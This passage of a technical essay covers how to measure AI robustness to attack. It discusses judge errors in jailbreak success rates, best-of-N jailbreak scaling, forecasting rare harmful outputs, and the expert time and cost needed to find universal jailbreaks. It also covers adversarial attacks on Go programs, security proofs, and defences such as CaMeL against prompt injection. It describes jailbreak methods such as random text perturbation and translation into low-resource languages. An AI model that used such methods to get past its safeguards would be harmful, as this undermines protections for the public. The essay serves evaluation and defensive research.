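Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for a single try per goal, the expected success rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successes (*t*) and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes (*f*), which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, *t* is 90% and *f* is 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* for each system can subtract *f* from the measured rate and divide by *t* − *f*, which recovers 50% in both cases. The judge's overall accuracy isn't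 enough to make this correction.

Published results contain errors of this sort. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

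Nguyen and colleagues report an even larger disagreement. They translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases across three models as successes. The language-model judge, which also rates how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the Vicuna responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping the attacker.

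A third judge, a trained classifier, put the success rate at 62.7% for the translation attack and zero for DeepInception, while the language-model judge put DeepInception at 37.3%. So no judge was consistently stricter than the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that deciding which judge is wrong would require independent labels for the individual responses.

Many tries also give the judge many chances to be wrong. If it mistakes 2% of harmless responses for successes, and the errors are independent, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 87% of the time. In the experiment that repeated plain requests 100 times, the phrase-matching judge counted at least one success for each of the 50 requests, but some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the question. Evaluators who report the best of many tries therefore need to check the judge on the selected responses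 as well as on a random sample.

### Curves of success against budget

Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how success grows with the number of tries in a 2024 paper, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack on text models makes random changes to a request, such as altering letters or capitals, and resubmits it until a version works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the pattern that Hughes and colleagues found. If *R<sub>N</sub>* is the share of goals achieved within *N* tries, then roughly

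$$-\log R_N\approx a\,N^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the attack, the model and the judge. When *R<sub>N</sub>* is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of goals that still fail. Each tenfold increase in tries then divides the remaining failures by the same factor, about 2.5 if *b* is 0.4. If every goal had the same chance per try, the failures would disappear much faster. They fall slowly because the easy goals succeed early and the hard ones remain.

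Feng and colleagues derive the pattern by assuming that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The exponent *b* then depends on how many goals have chances close to zero. An evaluator makes *n* tries at each goal, estimates *b* from the number of successes on each, and predicts the rate at a larger number *N*:

$$R_N\approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^b.$$

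If 60% of goals succeed within 100 tries and *b* is 0.4, the failure rate should fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 tries, a success rate of about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 harmful requests, using 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler calculation was off by 12 points because it treated each request's observed rate as its true rate, so it assumed that any request with no success in 100 tries would never succeed. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 83% and the true rate was 89%. The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a 95% success rate. Using 200 tries per request, it estimated 466, 382 and 197 in three cases where the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

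Which of two attacks succeeds more often sometimes depends on how many tries each gets. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes other models comply. By 15 tries the random changes were more successful, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

These predictions extend the measured range by a factor of ten, and nobody should trust them much further without checking. The formula always approaches 100% as the number of tries increases, so it would eventually overestimate the success rate against a system that never yields on half the goals. After a hundred failures in a row, an evaluator can't tell whether attacks on a goal never succeed or succeed once in 10,000 tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similarly slow approach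 to 100% from a model based on statistical physics, which makes the formula's shape more plausible but doesn't supply the numbers for a particular product. Feng and colleagues say that the fitted values describe the chosen requests under one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change with different requests.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

A developer might find that none of 1,000 test requests produces dangerous instructions, but users will send millions of requests after the model is released. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how dangerous the worst of those later requests will be. They start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that never produces the behaviour in testing may still have a small chance of doing so, and as users send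 more requests, they become more likely to send one with a larger chance.

Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, this often follows the pattern

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k},$$

where *c* and *k* are constants estimated from the test. Suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The tenfold increase halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will reach 10<sup>−2</sup>, and one in 100,000 will reach 10<sup>−1</sup>. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to succeed about a tenth of the time, even though the test itself probably produced no failure.

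The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues transform each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel family. These scores then lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, so the researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The forecast therefore depends on ten data points and can change with the test set.

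In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers then calculated how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, using the models' own word probabilities to measure chances too small to observe by sampling. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000.

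The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. When the method used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time, which matters to developers who want to avoid false reassurance.

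In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword specific to each substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Small chances can also add up when no single request is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

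Estimating small probabilities by sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate each request's risk and uses the estimates in extreme-value forecasts. One of its measures is the chance that at least one of *n* future requests exceeds a chosen level of risk. For example, if one request in 10,000 exceeds that level, a set of 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

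Jones and colleagues tested at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas large services handle billions a day. More importantly, their method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so their forecasts cover an attacker who sends more requests of the same kind but not one who changes method. They write that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model and that they did not study this.

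### Expert hours and the cost to break

Counting tries suits an automated attack better than a person who spends a day working out one good prompt. For people, evaluators can measure time or money instead. They then use an older idea from security, the cost to break: the smallest budget that lets an attacker reach a chosen rate of success. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$C(r)=\min\{B: W(B)\ge r\}.$$

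Safe makers have long rated safes by how many minutes they resist specified tools, and the authorities Kerckhoffs criticised rated battlefield ciphers in hours. On this view, a defence is good enough if breaking it takes more resources than the attacker has or expects to gain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures AI safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of malicious requests to one model. They found one in every system they tested. In tests for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, the search took 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

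The figures apply to narrow categories of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, the speaker says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers protect some subjects with extra filters and rely mostly on the model's training for others. The UK AI Security Institute found that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, and hardly at all on how capable the model is.

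Later models have not clearly taken longer to jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards.

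Counting hours of expert time also leaves out part of the effort behind an attack. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the institute's experts using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another model until it gave a recipe for anthrax. An attacker without that software would have to write it first. Search time depends partly on luck too, so the difference between one five-hour search and one seven-hour search may mean nothing.

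The non-profit FAR.AI measures the effort behind attacks in dollars. For the leaderboard announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and ran them against four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

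| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The first two costs are upper bounds on *C*. Someone broke Grok 4.5 for about $58, for example, and a better attacker might do it for less. The $14,200 shows only that this particular search had not succeeded by the time it had cost that much. It is not a lower bound, because a different method might break either model for a hundred dollars.

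### New methods and published ones

Test results for GPT-5.6 suggest that this worry is justified. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, describes OpenAI's safety documentation for the model. According to the post, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, while FAR.AI's search of public techniques found none in any area. Both results can be true, because OpenAI says it had addressed the specific attacks that the institute reported. But they show how much the measured effort depends on who is searching and with what.

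A curve of success rate against number of tries has the same weakness. Suppose the evaluator of the invoice assistant measures role-play attacks at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 tries and fits a curve to the results. The curve may predict role-play success at 1,000 tries very well, but it doesn't cover translated requests, which succeed 60% of the time on the first try. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone whose plans relied on the hours experts had needed until then had to measure the effort again.

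Publishing an attack method also reduces the effort needed to use it. The 10-minute result in the institute's comparison used a flaw that was already public, while the 7-hour result required a new jailbreak. The 10-minute figure leaves out the time someone else had spent finding the flaw. If a thousand people share a method that took seven hours to find, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. Evaluators should therefore report the effort of finding a method separately from the effort of reusing it.

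How long attackers can reuse a jailbreak depends on whether the developer hosts the model. A company that hosts its model can block a known jailbreak for everyone, which forces attackers to search for another. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the institute found that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals.

Even so, measures of effort are useful. Unlike the attackers that Nasr and colleagues assumed, most people who want to misuse a model have neither a cluster of processors nor years of experience. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop many of them. Measuring effort also distinguishes between systems that can all be broken. Some of the systems the institute tested fell to basic public jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. FAR.AI's hundredfold gap is large enough to rank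 the models against public techniques, whatever a more inventive attacker might do.

The ranking doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do. One method might cost an attacker $14,200 and unlock a working cyberattack, while another might cost nothing and produce only rude jokes. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards.

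Attackers can also choose a different model. If all four of FAR.AI's models could help with a task, the attacker would need to pay only the lowest price, $58, and stronger safeguards on the others would make no difference. Stronger safeguards matter when only the best-defended systems can do the task. The UK AI Security Institute argues that they can then delay misuse and give society time to prepare, a period sometimes called an "adaptation buffer". It cites external data that put open models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones at the end of 2025.

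## What search and proof can establish about the worst case

Measures of an attacker's effort cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Games are a good place to ask whether an evaluator can learn more, because the rules fix every legal move. Even an unexpected line of play must consist of legal moves, so the worst case has an exact definition, and in small games a computer can calculate it.

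### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Against a player who always plays scissors, the program wins with rock and loses with paper, so it gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game. Against a player who always plays paper it loses 0.1 a game, and against one who always plays rock it breaks even. An opponent who mixes the three moves gets a weighted average of these results, so no opponent can do better than by always playing paper.

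Always playing paper is the best response to the program, and the program's exploitability is what it loses to a best response, compared with the result that perfect play guarantees:

$$E(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\sigma}v(\pi,\sigma).$$

Here *v*(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against opponent σ, and *v*\* is the value of the game when both sides play perfectly, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.1. This is a worst-case score over all legal strategies, with no limit on the attacker's budget.

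An average over test opponents can hide the weakness. Against a pool of six players who always choose scissors and four who always choose paper, the program gains an average of 0.02 a game, and with the numbers reversed it loses 0.02. Its exploitability is 0.1 whichever pool is used for the test.

Exploitability does not measure how well a player takes advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that chooses each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but it only draws on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every time. The measure is also very coarse in chess. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent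 needs before it learns to win, which is close to measuring the resources needed to break a system.

### Why a learned opponent gives only a lower bound

Calculating a best response exactly means searching the whole tree of possible games. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, compared with about 10<sup>170</sup> for Go.

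They therefore train an opponent. Once the policy under test is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and finding a best response is an ordinary single-player learning problem. Their method combines a tree search with a neural network that learns which moves work well, and the search uses the fixed policy to predict replies. The approximate exploitability is the amount the trained opponent wins.

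Apart from sampling error, this figure can't exceed the true one, because the formula takes the minimum over all opponents and training has produced only one. A search that tried only rock against the 40/30/30 program would give an exploitability of zero. To see how large the shortfall can be, Timbers and colleagues ran their method on crude poker programs whose exploitability they could calculate. They compared its results with those of local best response, an older method that looks only a short way ahead and values positions as if the opponent will always call. The figures are in big blinds per game (the big blind is a standard compulsory bet) and sum the losses from both seats.

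| Program under test | True figure | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method fell about a third short of the true figure for one of the programs. The older method did well against the program that always calls, because it assumes that behavior, and badly against random play, which takes a longer plan to exploit. An evaluator can run both and keep the larger result, which is still a valid lower bound. For every program in this table, the larger result was within about 1% of the true figure, but an evaluator without the true figures could not have known that.

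The same method failed at chess. The opponent it trained learned to beat a version of a chess program saved early in training, but none of the versions saved later. Timbers and colleagues think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game by accident and so had nothing to learn from. The program was not especially strong. Even with its full search, it could not beat the standard engine Stockfish above level 5. Better opponents almost certainly existed, but the method did not find one.

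Testing a system against a strong opponent can understate how much it would lose to a best response. In Leduc, a tiny version of poker, a nearly unexploitable program won 0.72 a game from a weak one. That was about 30% of what a best response would have won, because a program that plays safely against everyone doesn't adapt to one opponent's mistakes.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from their own moves, and moved on to stronger versions as their results improved.

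The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so it couldn't pass until passing was safe, and trained a new attacker against the patched version.

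The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, meaning KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

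The attacker isn't good at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in games the team published as *Human games*. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers expected it to lose even with a better model of him, since it had not transferred well between versions of KataGo.

The attacker also transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Even those rates reveal a flaw in the programs, because the attacker loses to a weak amateur. In a discussion under the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers behind the attack calculated that a player who wins 3.5% of games against the top-rated human would rank among the best 250 in the world.

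People could also use the method themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top KataGo-based bot on a public server, without computer help during play. The attack matters to an evaluator because anyone skilled enough can now use it. This is true even if, as some commenters on the blog post objected, a person who relies on an attack found by heavy computation hasn't really outplayed the program.

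An ordinary test would rarely have triggered this weakness. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated in the same discussion that large rings of this kind come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

### Defended agents and new attackers

Wu responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings in them. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would withstand attackers trained against them.

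For another defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training an attacker against the result. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, because Wu suspected that KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, and Wu thought it counted a group's free points by adding up messages along the stones. That method works on a branching group but can count the same points repeatedly around a ring.

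| Defended program | Games won by a new attacker, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these attackers used rings. The transformer's result counts against Wu's theory as a full explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that these programs are vulnerable because they train only by playing against themselves. They also found a different kind of attack, which won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating a position.

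The defences still helped. At 65,536 visits, two of the new attackers won far less often than the original attack, which had won 97% of games at 4,096, and attacks on the defended programs generally took more computing power to train. One attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. They propose looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can train on many more of them.

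*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that uses less compute and trains no opponent. It looks for a varied collection of game situations in which an agent plays badly, and it doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. MADRID can find weaknesses quickly, but a situation that no opponent could bring about doesn't make the agent more exploitable.

### Ratings when strategies beat each other in cycles

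The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and a novice beats the attacker. No single scale of strength can represent a cycle like this, but the usual way to compare players is the Elo rating, which gives each player one number *r* and predicts the chance that player *i* beats player *j* from the difference:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show what goes wrong. If rock, paper and scissors play a tournament, all three get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for every pairing when the true chances are 0% and 100%. The ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if, for every three players, a loop of wins is equally likely in either direction:

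$$p_{ij}\,p_{jk}\,p_{ki}=p_{ik}\,p_{kj}\,p_{ji}.$$

Suppose three players form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Multiplying the win probabilities around the cycle gives 0.343 in one direction and 0.027 in the other. Elo ratings require these products to be equal, so no set of ratings will fit.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle in published results for two versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. One version, α<sub>v</sub>, beat the other, α<sub>p</sub>, in 70% of games, α<sub>p</sub> beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat α<sub>v</sub> in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Their extension, multidimensional Elo, gives each player extra numbers that describe its place in such cycles, and it predicted all three favourites correctly.

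Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Adding many copies of an opponent that a player beats raises the player's Elo rating, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that people can manipulate multidimensional Elo the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which is unaffected by copies because it scores every player against an equilibrium mixture of the pool, a mixture that no player in the pool can beat on average.

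Suppose KataGo plays 99 ordinary opponents that it always beats, and the ring attacker, which it beats 2.7% of the time. If it plays them all equally often, it wins 99% of its games. An evaluator with the full table of results would see the one bad row, and Nash averaging or multidimensional Elo could take it into account. Before anyone trained the attacker, though, the table had no such row. These methods correct how evaluators combine the results of known strategies, but they can't supply results for strategies that nobody has found yet.

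### What a search that finds nothing shows

In three of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the newly trained attacker did poorly against KataGo. The attacker from the final round then beat every earlier version of KataGo, including the versions from those three rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these three versions had been no more robust than the final one, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck during training. An evaluator who stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was now hard to exploit.

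Random trials allow a more exact statement. If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials, the bound is just under 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

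A bound estimated from trials covers only contexts drawn in the same way as those trials. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 of its games against the attacker that had exploited its passing, so at 95% confidence that attacker's chance of winning a game was below 0.3%. The ring attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won all 1,048 of its games against the same patched program playing without search. The bound still held for the first attacker, but nobody would use that attacker again.

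When a test does find failures, the evaluator may want to know how many kinds remain unseen. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *n* random trials turn up *N*<sub>1</sub> kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove one of the *n* trials at random. The chance that it showed a kind of failure not seen in any other trial is *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, because *N*<sub>1</sub> of the trials showed such a failure.

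Suppose the evaluator of the invoice assistant samples 2,000 conversations from ordinary use and finds 60 failures of 14 kinds, 6 of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that a new conversation will fail in a way not seen in the sample is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If users hold a million conversations a day, about 3,000 of them will fail in a way that isn't on the evaluator's list, and a filter built from the list may miss them.

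The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator sorts failures into kinds, and it gives equal weight to a rude joke and a forged invoice. After a test with no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, so the 3/*n* bound is better to report. Most importantly, the estimate assumes that the next conversation comes from the same source as the others, but an attacker who has read the list of 14 kinds will try something else.

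Outside random sampling, the value of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if one existed. For example, an evaluator might start out thinking there is an even chance that a weakness exists. If the search would find it 70% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 23%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%. Evaluators can estimate how often a search would succeed by planting weaknesses and counting how many it finds, much as the poker experiment used programs with known flaws. But evaluators can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about, and the search may be worse at finding others.

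### Herley's asymmetry

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argues that observation can prove a system insecure but can't prove it secure. A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but a claim of security concerns an open-ended future, so an attack may still come after years of use without one.

He then considers how this affects advice. One successful attack can refute the claim "This filter is enough to keep the assistant secure." Refuting "An assistant without this filter is insecure" would take an unfiltered assistant that is known to be secure, and no observation can identify one. New attacks can therefore justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can show that a safeguard was unnecessary, so safeguards accumulate.

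Herley gives passwords as an example. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to keep a break-in at one from spreading to the others. If people treat this as necessary, someone with 100 accounts has to remember about as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of π. Herley has used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the standard advice.

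Claiming only that a safeguard improves security doesn't by itself make the claim testable. If systems with the safeguard fare no better than those without it, its supporters can reply that it is a second line of defence, or that attackers currently have an easier route. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. For example, "This filter will halve the success rate of these contestants over the next three months" could turn out to be false. FAR.AI's report that a search costing $14,200 found no universal jailbreak in a particular model is also checkable, because it concerns a search that has already taken place.

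Even so, failed attacks provide some evidence of security. Scientists can't prove by observation that all copper conducts electricity, but they have good reason to believe it because they can assume the next sample will resemble the earlier ones. Security evaluators can't make that assumption about attacks, since an attacker has every reason to make the next one different.

### What a proof covers

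A proof can cover every strategy in a set, including those nobody has tried. But it applies to a model of the system under stated assumptions, and attackers can exploit differences between the model and the real system or violate the assumptions.

*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) collects examples of attacks that got around security proofs by exploiting what the proofs assumed or left out. The best known involves seL4, the core of an operating system, for which researchers proved that programs couldn't read each other's secrets. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. The Spectre attack later got around it by measuring small differences in processor timing, which the proof had not modelled. In another case, Bognar and colleagues found nine assumptions behind two supposedly proven hardware designs and used each one to break the designs.

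Cryptographers had met the same difficulty by the 1990s. DFC, a candidate for the American encryption standard, came with a proof that it resisted certain kinds of attack. According to the American standards institute's *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with methods outside the proof's model, and its designers agreed that it had to be secure without relying on the proof.

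Proofs can nevertheless eliminate whole classes of errors. *The HACMS program*, an account of a project to build software without exploitable bugs, describes a test in which John Regehr and his colleagues fed random programs to C compilers, which translate source code into machine code. They reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, were in parts that the proof assumed were correct. They found no bugs in the proved part after six years of processor time, but they found some in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested.

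Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot conclude that nobody can prove a real system invulnerable, because proofs concern formal objects and attacks happen to physical ones. Böhme accepts this but thinks the gap between the two can shrink. When an attack succeeds against a system that was proven secure, engineers can repair the system, find out why the method of proof missed the flaw, and correct the method. After Spectre, for example, a proof of secrecy also has to cover timing.

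### A certified radius for image classifiers

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, gives a guarantee about changes to an image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

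$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image's numbers.

If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat", the radius is 0.5 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Even if the classifier's mistakes were where they would do the most damage, a change of length 0.3 could reduce the share of "cat" answers only from 90% to about 75%. The guarantee ends at 0.64 because a change of that length could reduce the share to 50%.

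No attack inside the radius can succeed, whoever invents it and however much computing power they have. But the radius is small. A typical test image has about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly across them, moves each number by less than half a step on the usual scale of 255. Research on image attacks often lets every number change by up to 8 steps, which allows a total length of up to about 12. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on it also usually changes it by far more than the radius. On the large image collection ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

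The system can't examine all possible noisy copies, so it has to estimate *p* from a sample, and the zero-failure bound applies again. If 100,000 copies are all classified as "cat", the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The bound holds against an attacker here because the system draws the noise itself and the attacker can't influence it. The attacker does control the change to the input, but the theorem covers every change within the radius.

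Text has no comparable notion of a small change, since replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues gave a guarantee for the narrower case of an attacker who adds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. Their method deletes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the method detects the attack whatever text was added. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

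### Agents that cannot take certain actions

For agents, the more practical guarantees concern actions. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that assumes the language model can be fooled and limits the consequences.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One language model, working from the user's request alone, writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it. A separate model with no tools reads the notes and extracts the two items. Planted text in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never sees the notes.

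An attacker could still replace Bob's address with their own. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and an ordinary program checks these labels against a policy before each action. The policy might allow the assistant to send a document only to people who already have access to it. If the address is the attacker's, the check fails and the assistant stops or asks the user.

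On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That suggests a reasonable drop in completed tasks on that benchmark, but someone has to write the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading. Information can also leak indirectly, for example if a secret value determines how many times the assistant contacts an outside website.

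Other groups have developed the approach further. Later in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six design patterns based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A Microsoft team led by Manuel Costa built an agent called FIDES, which tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness and can hide untrusted text from its planning model.

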